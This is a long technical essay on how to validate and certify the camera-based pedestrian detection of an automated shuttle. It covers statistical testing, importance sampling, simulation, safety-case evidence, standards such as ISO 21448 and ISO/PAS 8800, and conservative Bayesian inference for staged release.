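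A vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane is a greater danger. The car meets one every 50 hours and would always hit it if the car didn't react, and a tenth of the collisions would be fatal. To limit deaths from this scenario to one per billion hours, the system may fail in at most 1 of 2 million encounters. Nobody could stage that many on a test track, so the designers use the two-out-of-three vote.

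The team next needs to know which conditions affect the sensors. Experts list candidates, and the team tests them on a track, recording the sensor data so that later software versions can process the same runs. One example uses artificial data to study how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects the stopped vehicle: the vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the approaching car's speed, and rain. The team could change one factor at a time from a common baseline, with 20 runs of each of the five settings, or run all 2⁴ = 16 combinations six times each.

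The first plan takes 100 runs and shows that offset and speed matter. The second takes 96 and also shows that the angle matters and that its effect depends on speed. Its confidence intervals are about a third narrower as well. The formula behind the artificial data explains the difference. With each factor coded as −1 for its low value and +1 for its high value, it is

response = 3 + offset − 2 · angle + 3 · speed − 2 · angle · speed + noise

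At low speed, the two terms that contain the angle cancel, so a team that varies the angle only at low speed sees no effect. At high speed, the two terms add up to −4 · angle.

Like testing pairs of conditions, this screening works only if few factors matter and the important interactions are simple. Engineers normally drop weak factors from the model, but they keep any that affect several sensors at once, because these can undermine the redundancy.

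Engineers put the remaining factors into a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends only on the quantities with arrows leading to it, so engineers can estimate the parts from different data. For the stopped vehicle, they take typical speeds and positions from customers' cars and measure sensor performance in 1,000 re-enactments on a test track. If arrows run from rain to every sensor and to the brakes, late detections and long braking distances occur together in the network, as they do on the road.

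Finally, a program draws 100,000 random cases from the network. In each case it uses the middle one of the three detection distances, because that is where the second sensor reports the vehicle and completes the vote. It then calculates the speed of any collision:

*v*_crash = √(*v*² − 2*ad*)

Here *v* is the car's initial speed, *a* its deceleration and *d* its distance from the obstacle when it starts to brake. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop. If it has only 15 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. The model can therefore distinguish a late detection from a complete miss.

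In the example, the simulation predicted 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the human rate. Most of the risk came from high speed. A lower speed limit for the whole system would have made it much less useful, so the designers limited only how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

This simulation draws sensor errors from distributions that engineers measured on real sensors. It contains no images, so it doesn't depend on realistic graphics. But it can reproduce only the kinds of failure that the engineers have measured or added to the model. They still treat complete sensor failures as independent where they know of no shared cause.

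### Importance sampling

Testers who can stage or simulate encounters don't have to follow the proportions of real operation. With importance sampling, they deliberately choose too many dangerous encounters and then correct for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use this correction to estimate crash rates. For the shuttle it becomes

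failure probability ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *W*(*x*ᵢ) · e(*x*ᵢ), with *W*(*x*) = P(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

As before, P(*x*) is the probability of encounter *x* in real operation, and e(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The new term, *q*(*x*), is the probability of *x* in the test. Wiesbrock's correction for the cat-and-dog testers uses the same weights to repair an unrepresentative sample, whereas importance sampling makes the sample unrepresentative on purpose to gain precision.

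Suppose the shuttle's component fails only in difficult encounters, which make up 1 in 1,000 of all encounters, and it fails in a tenth of those. The developers can run random encounters or only the difficult ones.

| | Random encounters | Difficult encounters only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| Expected failures | 100 | 90 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Estimated failure probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
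| Standard error, as a share of the estimate | 10% | 10% |

The relative standard error is √((1 − *r*)/(*rn*)), where *r* is the share of runs that fail and *n* is the number of runs. Both columns have the same relative standard error, but the second requires about 1,100 times fewer runs.

The developers must know how common the difficult encounters are. If they make up 1 in 500 encounters instead of 1 in 1,000, the real failure probability is twice the estimate. Measuring a share of 1 in 1,000 to within 10 percent takes about 100,000 random encounters, and the shuttle would need about a million hours of service to meet that many. The developers don't need to run the component to count difficult encounters, so they could use weather records or roadside cameras instead.

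The developers must also know that the component doesn't fail outside the difficult encounters. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) requires the test distribution to include every case in which the system can fail. If the component also misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in ordinary encounters, its true failure probability is about 2 in 10,000, but the 900 difficult runs would still give an estimate of 1 in 10,000 with the same small standard error. The developers would again need about 30,000 ordinary encounters without a miss to rule out such a miss rate.

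Mixing random and difficult runs meets the condition but makes the estimate unstable. Suppose half of 1,800 runs are random and half are difficult. A failure in a difficult encounter has a weight of about 0.002, but one in an ordinary encounter has a weight of 2, so a single failure in an ordinary encounter would raise the estimate from 1 to about 12 in 10,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a limited number of runs, which would at least show the developers how uncertain the estimate is.

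*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) does not use scenario probabilities. It presents a proof that its method gives approximately the same result as a probability-based one when testers compare two highly automated vehicles. Such a comparison can help a buyer choose between shuttles, but it doesn't show whether either meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Subset simulation is another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure. It works in stages, breaking the small probability into a product of larger ones. According to *SCARCE* (2026), ordinary sampling takes about 10 million runs to measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10 percent. With subset simulation, the shuttle's developers might first estimate how often the component detects a pedestrian only within 15 metres, then what fraction of those late detections come only within 10 metres, and so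 on. Four stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 10,000. Experts normally have to design the stages. *SCARCE* identifies this as the method's bottleneck and tries to replace expert design with learning from data.

Extreme value analysis applies a similar idea to recorded driving. Analysts measure how close each encounter came to an accident, fit a curve to the closest encounters, and extrapolate to accidents. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes studies in which this took much less driving than a conventional test and gave results consistent with traffic statistics. The results depended heavily on how the analysts measured closeness. Both methods also assume that failures are extreme versions of near failures. A component that detects nearly everyone at 20 metres but never detects a person in a carnival costume could fail without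 any earlier late detections to warn of the problem.

### Accelerated tests of whole vehicles

Dangerous traffic situations develop over many steps, so researchers have trained simulated road users to create them. An influential example is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) credits this research with showing that learned methods can actively expose failures.

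The newer method of Liu and colleagues starts with simulated traffic that behaves like human drivers. At each moment, a program takes every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle could make and multiplies its probability by the chance that it would lead to a crash. To estimate that chance, the program uses a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle under test. It then makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to do something dangerous and leaves the others unchanged. If the test raises a manoeuvre's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

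Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 simulated laps of a Michigan test site took 936 hours of running time. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular moment. Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

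A car that crashes about once every 330 miles would also have crashed often in ordinary simulated traffic. The method would be far more valuable for a system near the human rate of one crash in about 330,000 miles, but this trial doesn't show how well it works for such a system. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. These rates agree partly because the researchers had adjusted the frequency of simulated human errors to match crash statistics.

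In a separate test of 14 driving skills, Autoware passed six. It had a collision in 79 percent of cases when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in none when the pedestrian used one. To certify a skill, Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case also passes similar ones. They use a smaller margin of similarity for harder cases, but assume there are no hidden failures within it. The sofa detector, whose score fell sharply between two camera angles, shows why this assumption would be risky for a vision component.

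These Autoware results don't show how well the software would work with cameras, because the simulation gave it the true position of every road user. In a small trial on a real track, a Tesla using its own sensors avoided a dummy car and a dummy child in all ten runs. With only ten passes, the failure rate in such runs could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The method also looks for danger in how other road users move, and judges that danger by how well a human driver would cope. So the method would not single out a pedestrian who is easy for a human to see but hard for the camera component to detect. Developers need images to speed up the search for such pedestrians.

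### Simulated and real images

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) created *Scenic*, a programming language for describing distributions of scenes. A tester can ask for a car 20 to 40 metres ahead, up to 10 metres to either side, and facing within 5 degrees of the direction of the road. The program picks random scenes that fit the description, and a simulator turns them into labelled images. Fremont and colleagues tested a car detector this way, using the video game Grand Theft Auto V as the simulator, and found that the detector performed worse when one car partly hid another. Replacing some of its training images with images of this kind greatly improved its performance on them.

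This shows that synthetic images can expose a weakness and help repair it. They can support a failure-rate claim only if the component fails on them about as often as on real images, and in the same situations.

Two recent publications describe the gap between simulation and reality, but neither compares a detector's misses on simulated images with its misses on matching real ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that models of sensors and their surroundings are not yet accurate enough for complete simulation, and that even small inaccuracies can greatly affect the results. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues still named simulated sensor data as one of the two main sources of difference between simulation and reality, along with the behaviour of simulated people.

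Developers can make that comparison for their own component. They could stage 1,000 difficult encounters on a track, recreate each one in the simulator, and run the component on both versions. If the component misses the pedestrian in 100 encounters on the track and 100 in the simulator, the simulator gives the right average miss rate. But if only 20 encounters are misses in both versions, the simulator is poor at predicting which encounters the component will miss, since chance alone would produce about ten matches. Importance sampling based on the simulator would then concentrate on the wrong encounters.

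Even if simulated and real results agree well on difficult encounters, they may not agree on ordinary ones. To show directly that the component misses at most 1 in 10,000 real pedestrians of the kind it detects in simulation, the developers would need 29,956 randomly sampled real encounters with such pedestrians and no misses. Extra simulated runs can't replace these encounters, because even ten million would measure the miss rate on simulated images very precisely but not how much it differs from the rate on real images.

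A partial solution is to place virtual objects in real images. The background, light and lens are real, and only the added objects could look wrong. The Michigan test site can insert simulated vehicles into the images from a real car's camera as the car drives, although Liu and colleagues skipped this step and sent the car the vehicles' positions instead.

Car makers commonly replay recorded sensor data through new versions of their software, which requires no artificial images. If the shuttle's developers had recorded 29,956 random encounters lasting ten seconds each, one computer could replay them all at normal speed in about 83 hours after every update. A new camera or mounting position could make the recordings unsuitable, and they become less representative as traffic changes. The people who train the component should not have access to the recordings, as Werling and colleagues advise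 for all validation data. Otherwise the component may perform better on the recorded pedestrians without performing better on new ones.

### Verifying the whole control loop

A recording doesn't change when the component makes a mistake. If the component reports a pedestrian late, the shuttle brakes late, and its next image should show the pedestrian closer than the recording does. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies such effects without simulating images, by representing the camera and its neural network by their error probabilities.

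One method divides the vehicle's possible states, such as its positions and speeds, into a limited number of cells. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often the network gives each possible answer in each cell. The data are limited, so each probability is estimated as a range. The rules of the controller and the vehicle's motion are known, so a program can follow every possible sequence of states and find the highest probability of an unsafe run that the ranges allow. The result is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, a run is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β.

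Suppose the shuttle's component has three chances to detect a pedestrian, at long, medium and short range, and the shuttle can still stop after the third. The developers measure miss rates of 10 to 20 percent, 2 to 4 percent and 0.5 to 1 percent, respectively. If the highest rate applies each time, the component misses the pedestrian all three times with a probability of 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.01, or 0.8 in 10,000, which meets the target.

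The error rates may differ on another route, so Peper and colleagues add a check for new environments. They collect new runs and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. If that probability is low, the developers can't rely on the original guarantee in the new environment. In one trial, a neural network estimated the position of a simulated car from images while the car rocked back and forth to climb out of a valley. The check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. This task was far simpler than driving on a street, because the car's state consisted only of its position and speed.

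The method also has a version of the common-cause problem. Its model samples the environment's random influence independently at each step, but a pedestrian wears the same coat throughout an encounter. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 wears a coat that makes the component miss 60 percent of the time at every range. These pedestrians raise the overall miss rate at short range by less than 0.06 percentage points, which the developers would hardly notice. But the component misses about 22 percent of them (0.6³) all three times. That adds 2.2 misses in 10,000 encounters, more than twice the shuttle's target. The developers could add the type of coat to the model if they knew it mattered, but each added condition multiplies the number of error rates they have to measure.

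## What evidence should a safety case contain before acceptance?

Before the shuttle carries passengers, an assessor from outside the development team has to judge whether the test results and the assumptions that replace some of the testing together show that it is safe enough. The safety case is easier to assess if it starts from the amount of harm the public will tolerate and works down to the camera, because the assessor can then see what each piece of evidence is for.

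### The quantitative risk norm

ISO 26262 starts from a list of hazards and operational situations. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that this approach doesn't suit automated vehicles, because nobody can show that the list is complete and the situations a vehicle meets depend partly on its own decisions. For example, brakes that manage only 4 metres per second squared endanger a human driver who expects more. An automated vehicle can slow down and keep a longer gap if its software accounts for the weak brakes, so it seldom needs to brake harder. How often it needs hard braking therefore depends on its design, and engineers can't treat that frequency as a fixed input to the analysis.

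Warg and colleagues begin with consequences instead. They divide them into classes, such as light, severe and fatal injuries, and give each class a maximum frequency. The classes can also include frights and dented bodywork. They then sort incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h, or one at 10 to 70 km/h. Every conceivable incident must belong to exactly one type. For each consequence class *j*, the developers must show that

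*f*ⱼ₁ + *f*ⱼ₂ + … + *f*ⱼₙ ≤ limitⱼ

where *f*ⱼₖ is the frequency of incidents of type *k* that lead to consequence *j*. Suppose 70 percent of low-speed collisions with pedestrians cause light injuries and 30 percent cause moderate ones. If the developers allow one such collision per million hours, these collisions use up 0.3 per million hours of the limit for moderate injuries. Each incident type, with its permitted frequency, becomes one safety goal.

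The set of goals is complete by definition. A collision with someone in a carnival costume who steps out from behind a van is a collision with a pedestrian, even if nobody thought of the costume or the van. But the developers still have to show that such collisions are rare enough, so they need to know how the camera performs with costumes and vans. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity remains, and they move the analysis of situations to the design stage. Completeness is then hard to achieve in the evidence that the vehicle meets the goals, rather than in the list of goals. Werling and colleagues, who still work from hazardous scenarios, say they know of no method that can be claimed to find them all.

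### From the vehicle's budget to the camera's target

The limits in a risk norm can be based on how often human drivers cause injuries. BMW's framework requires a positive risk balance, meaning that the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers would in the same conditions, with an added safety factor. Werling and colleagues use illustrative figures in which human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of motorway traffic jams. The system's rate of severe or fatal injuries must therefore stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour divided by the safety factor.

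Suppose the shuttle's norm allows 10⁻⁷ harmful collisions per hour with pedestrians whom the camera component misses. Brake faults, planning errors and sudden stops that throw passengers off their feet have their own shares. A fleet of 20 shuttles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would then cause one such collision a century. The shuttle has 0.1 encounters per hour, and 1 percent of misses cause harm, because the shuttle is slow and most people step out of its way. The permitted miss probability is

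10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴

This is the target of 1 in 10,000, and it is only as reliable as the numbers it comes from.

| Encounters per hour | Misses that cause harm | Permitted miss probability | Random encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 500,000 | about 1.5 million |

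The operator can count encounters from the roadside. The share of misses that cause harm is harder to establish, because the people the camera misses may not be typical. If they are mostly small children who run out from behind vans, few will step back in time. To show directly that at most 1 percent of misses cause harm, the developers would need 299 misses without harm. They could stage these only with dummies or in simulation, so the estimated share would also depend on assumptions about how people react.

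Salay and colleagues provide a general form for this step. Between the argument for the whole vehicle and the tests of the component, they place a linking argument that limits the probability of a crash in each kind of scenario:

crash probability ≤ exposure to the scenario × chance of a dangerous run of misses × chance that such a run causes a crash

The limits for all scenarios, plus an allowance for scenarios nobody has analysed, must add up to no more than the component's budget. Every step from the test results to the conclusion is arithmetic, so an assessor who doubts the conclusion can trace the doubt to a particular number. For the allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 percent is a fair guide only if automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers,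 and they may not, because a camera can overlook a person in plain view.

The worked example also shows why an assessor should check the units. Its limit for hitting a stopped car is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second. An hour has 36,000 tenths of a second, so the limit is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. An assessor who overlooked the unit could think the limit was close to the shuttle's budget. The limit is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that a stopped car is waiting at every junction and that every run of at least 14 misses ends in a crash.

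Almost 90 percent of that limit comes from crowded scenes, although these make up at most 4.3 percent of the total. The detector missed 4.5 percent of the cars ahead in crowded scenes and 5.2 percent in ordinary ones. But the crowded sample had only 67 images, so the margin for sampling error raised the rate for crowded scenes to 11 percent. The team could probably lower the limit a good deal just by collecting more images of crowded streets.

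### The evidence and the grounds for refusal

The safety case should first describe the operational design domain, because every later figure applies only inside it. For the shuttle, the description should state the route, timetable, top speed, light and weather, and explain how the shuttle will detect that it has reached each limit. An assessor should refuse a description that excludes fog if nothing on the shuttle can detect fog. There is stronger reason to refuse one that excludes some kinds of people, because an operator can keep the shuttle in the depot when it snows but can't choose who crosses the road. The requirements that Borg and colleagues wrote for their simulated braking system cover only upright pedestrians, which on a real street would leave out anyone who had fallen.

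The safety case should next contain a test on encounters drawn at random from real operation, with an upper limit on the miss probability and a confidence level. An assessor should reject the result if the developers counted camera frames as separate trials, set the number of allowed misses after seeing the data, or used the same recordings to train the component. A sound test can still be too short. About 3,000 encounters without a miss show only that the component misses at most 1 in 1,000. A test that is too short is a reason to keep an attendant on board until there is more evidence, but it doesn't show that the shuttle is dangerous.

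The safety case also needs separate limits for a few vulnerable groups and dangerous conditions that the average could hide, such as wheelchair users and unlit crossings. Supporting a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters takes 2,995 encounters without a miss in each class. The assessor should refuse acceptance if any of these classes has no data, or passes only after the developers merge it with an easier one. Warg and colleagues make the related ethical point that the public would hardly accept a budget that assigned all the permitted deaths to collisions with children, even if the automated vehicle killed fewer people than human drivers do.

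The estimate of what remains unseen matters most when the developers chose their test encounters, because a truly random test already includes rare situations in proportion to how often they occur. Developers who chose their encounters also need a reason to expect a low enough miss rate in the unseen classes, such as results on classes they kept out of training. The assessor should reject the claim if the developers have no such reason, or if they counted the classes from the component's own output.

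If the case relies on several sensors, it needs evidence about how often they miss the same person. An assessor should reject a calculation that multiplies the sensors' miss rates unless the case also includes enough joint tests or a search for shared causes of misses, such as heavy rain.

A monitoring plan has to specify how the operator will find misses, who will review them and what will make the operator stop the service. A plan that relies only on the component's own log is a reason for refusal, because the log leaves out the people the component missed. Misses are too rare to give an early warning. The 20 shuttles have 10,000 encounters a year, so a component at its limit misses one person a year on average. If the operator suspends service after four misses in a year, this component will trigger a suspension in about 2 percent of years. A component that misses three times as many people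 on average will do so in only 35 percent. The operator should therefore also track more frequent signs of trouble, such as late detections of pedestrians.

The last item is a rule for which tests the developers must repeat after each kind of change. An assessor should reject a rule that allows a retrained component to go into service based on the previous version's test results.

### What the standards ask for

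Five documents guide most work of this kind, including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) requires an acceptance criterion, which describes a reasonable level of risk, and validation targets, which developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. Its examples use letters in place of numbers, such as one accident per X km. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and is changing too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so developers must build an argument for each project.

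UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and Koopman was its main author. It lists topics that a safety case must address and calls for developers to track safety indicators in operation. AMLAS is a procedure from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to limit how much worse a component may perform on new data than on its training data.

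| Document | Edition | What it asks for | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Evaluation of known and unknown scenarios, then monitoring in operation | The developer's acceptance criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | A safety argument for the AI parts, with periodic re-evaluation | Requirements for the whole vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A broad safety case, independent assessment and safety indicators | The developer's safety case |
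| AMLAS | 2021 | 34 items of evidence, produced in six stages | Requirements for the whole system |
| EASA guidance | Second issue, 2024 | Controlled data and training, with limits on performance on new data | Existing aircraft safety rules |

None of them sets a maximum miss rate for a vision component, though some related rules do contain numerical limits. Aircraft rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 limits random hardware failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour at its strictest integrity level. Neither figure limits how often a working detector may miss a person.

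Werling and colleagues also criticise the ISO documents for not explaining clearly how to break the vehicle's acceptable risk down into component targets. ISO 21448 recommends this step but gives only vague guidance, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it has already been done. The linking argument of Salay and colleagues is one way to do it.

A new edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision since February 2026.

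### SMIRK, a published safety case

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS to build a complete safety case for the camera component of SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system, and published it with the system's software and data. When the radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. To prevent ghost braking, a second network then compares the image with the training data and rejects anything too unfamiliar.

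The independent test used 208,884 images that had played no part in training.

| Requirement | Limit | Result with both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Groups of five successive images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 2.3% |

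The component met all these requirements. In 25 more simulated scenarios with pedestrians, the car always began emergency braking as soon as the radar raised the alarm. In two of them it still hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second, because the pedestrian was too close. Borg and colleagues counted both runs as passes because the requirement was to brake.

Despite their number, the images show only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the component would perform on a different person, and would support only a very weak claim about pedestrians in general.

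The results also show how an average can hide failures concentrated on one type of pedestrian. Within 80 metres, the second network cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, it caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The training images included no construction worker, so the network probably rejected his clothing as unfamiliar. This concentration didn't matter under a limit of 7 percent, but an assessor with a separate limit for road workers would have had reason to ask for changes.

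Borg and colleagues took several limits from earlier examples, including one in the AMLAS guidance, and checked that SMIRK could meet them. They did not derive these limits from a tolerable number of injuries, so the safety case supports the claim that SMIRK meets its requirements but doesn't show that a real car meeting them would be safe. They warn against using SMIRK in any real vehicle. SMIRK is useful as an open example because outsiders can check every figure.

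### The approval of BMW's system

BMW's traffic-jam system has regulatory approval and is in customers' cars. Werling and colleagues describe how the engineers add up the estimated injury rates from all hazardous scenarios and release the system only if the total meets the positive risk balance. If the total is too high, they find which factors contribute most and change the design or collect more data.

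After release, BMW compares the fleet's behaviour with the assumptions in the safety case. For example, a team works around the clock to review every case in which a car stopped itself because the driver did not take over. If such stops cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. The UN rules for automated lane keeping require this kind of monitoring.

Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within the expected norms, but they give no crash or injury rates, and the figures in their examples are illustrative. Outsiders can therefore check the form of the argument, but not whether the real numbers support it. The regulator may have seen much more data. The approval is good evidence that a risk-based argument can satisfy a regulator, but weaker evidence about how large the remaining risk is.

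### Releasing in stages

A developer who can't collect 29,956 encounters before release might start with a small service and expand it as long as nothing goes wrong. To judge how much each stage proves, an assessor must combine the new results with what the engineers already had reason to believe. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this purpose.

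Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior, which is a full probability distribution over the failure probability, set before the test. Engineers can rarely justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a belief they can defend, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the component misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000". The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with that belief.

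For the shuttle's target, the least favourable prior puts 90 percent of the probability at a miss rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 percent just above 1 in 10,000. After *n* encounters without a miss, the confidence that the component meets its target is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ]

Here θ is the engineers' initial confidence (0.9), ε the miss rate they believe in (0.00001) and *p*₀ the target (0.0001).

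| Initial confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

These figures measure confidence in the component itself, unlike the 95 percent in an ordinary test. If the developers have good reasons for their initial belief, they need less than a third of the 29,956 encounters. A single miss would remove this saving, since they would then need about 33,900 encounters even if their initial belief meant a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000.

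The same approach shows how much risk each stage carries. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalised the practice of starting cautiously and expanding operation as confidence grows. For the shuttle, with the same 90 percent belief and nothing known about the other 10 percent, the limits are as follows.

| Encounters so far without a miss | Highest chance of at least one miss in the next 1,000 |
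|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% |

The first stage is the most dangerous, because the engineers may be wrong and the component may miss almost everyone. An attendant who can brake should therefore watch the road during this stage. The risk of missing someone in 1,000 encounters never falls below about 1 percent, because even a component that misses 1 person in 100,000 carries that risk.

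The engineer in Littlewood and Strigini's argument started without any such belief and had only about an even chance of getting through a second 1,000 encounters without a miss. Here the chance is at least 96.4 percent, and the whole difference comes from the initial belief, so the assessor should ask what supports it. Strong support would be a record of miss rates, measured in service, for similar components that the same team developed in the same way. Few such records are public for learned vision components, so an initial belief of 90 percent may have little evidence behind it.

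The calculation also assumes that the component and its surroundings stay the same from one stage to the next. Adding vehicles on the same route fits this assumption if traffic doesn't change, but extending the service to a new district breaks it because different people cross the road there.

### What survives retraining

After the developers retrain the component, the count of encounters per hour and the recordings of those encounters remain valid. The risk norm also stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the design. In the linking argument of Salay and colleagues, retraining changes only the miss rates at the bottom, and the higher limits follow by arithmetic. However, the share of misses that cause harm needs to be rechecked, because the new version may miss different people.

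A miss rate established for an old version doesn't automatically apply to a new one. Suppose the developers were 95 percent confident that the old version met the target, and are 99 percent confident that the new one is no worse. They can then be at least 94 percent confident that the new version meets the target, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 5 percent plus 1 percent. If they are only 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse, that minimum falls to 85 percent. Good average scores don't show that a new version is no worse, because retraining can improve the average while making the component worse at detecting, say, wheelchair users.

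A stronger approach is to run the new version on the 29,956 recorded encounters. If it misses nobody, it has passed the full test itself, provided the recordings still represent the traffic and were not used in training. The recordings lose value if the team uses them to choose between versions. If the team tested 20 unrelated versions, each just over the limit, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would pass. Versions of one network resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but the team should still limit the number of attempts and keep adding recordings.

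A new camera may require new recordings, and a new route requires new traffic counts as well as a new random sample.

ISO/PAS 8800 includes retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment among the activities of the operating phase. A developer who plans monthly updates should therefore work out before release how much time and money revalidation will take, because a safety case that takes a year to renew is of little use for a component that changes every month.

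### Numbers or process?

Engineers disagree about how much of a safety case should consist of numbers. Warg and colleagues want a quantitative framework for the whole argument, supported by qualitative evidence. One of their reasons is that integrity levels don't account for how failure rates add up across elements. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software elements can inherit the integrity level of a single safety goal. If the goal allowed one failure in a million hours and each of 1,000 elements failed that often, the system could fail once in 1,000 hours. Developers who work with frequencies would notice this as soon as they added them up.

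They admit that such a norm may be controversial, because it sets an explicit limit on how many people a vehicle may kill or injure per hour of operation. They reply that existing standards contain the same judgement in a less visible form. This seems right, because a regulator who approves any vehicle accepts some deaths. The public can also dispute a stated figure more easily than a hidden one.

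A stronger objection from those who rely on process and qualitative argument is that many numbers can't be tested. Butler and Finelli showed this for aircraft software in 1993. Werling and colleagues, who otherwise favour numbers, say there is still no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. So for ordinary programming faults they use the methods in ISO 26262, such as reviews and strict development rules, which experience on past projects supports. Borg and colleagues cite researchers who argue that accuracy figures for a learned component can't establish that it is safe.

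Few published data show how often components fail after a team has followed the process in AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800, so an assessor can't tell how much safety the process provides. Conservative Bayesian inference partly addresses this, because good process can justify an initial level of confidence and testing can then raise it. But engineers who start out 80 percent confident need about twice as many encounters as those who start out 90 percent confident, and an assessor can hardly tell from documents which starting level is justified.

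How much an assessor relies on each kind of evidence should therefore depend on the target. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, testing can support only a small part of the claim, and design, analysis and process have to support the rest. But the shuttle's developers could complete their test in about three years with attendants on board. If they offered only a well-documented process, the assessor should refuse to let the shuttle run without attendants, because they could carry out the missing test.
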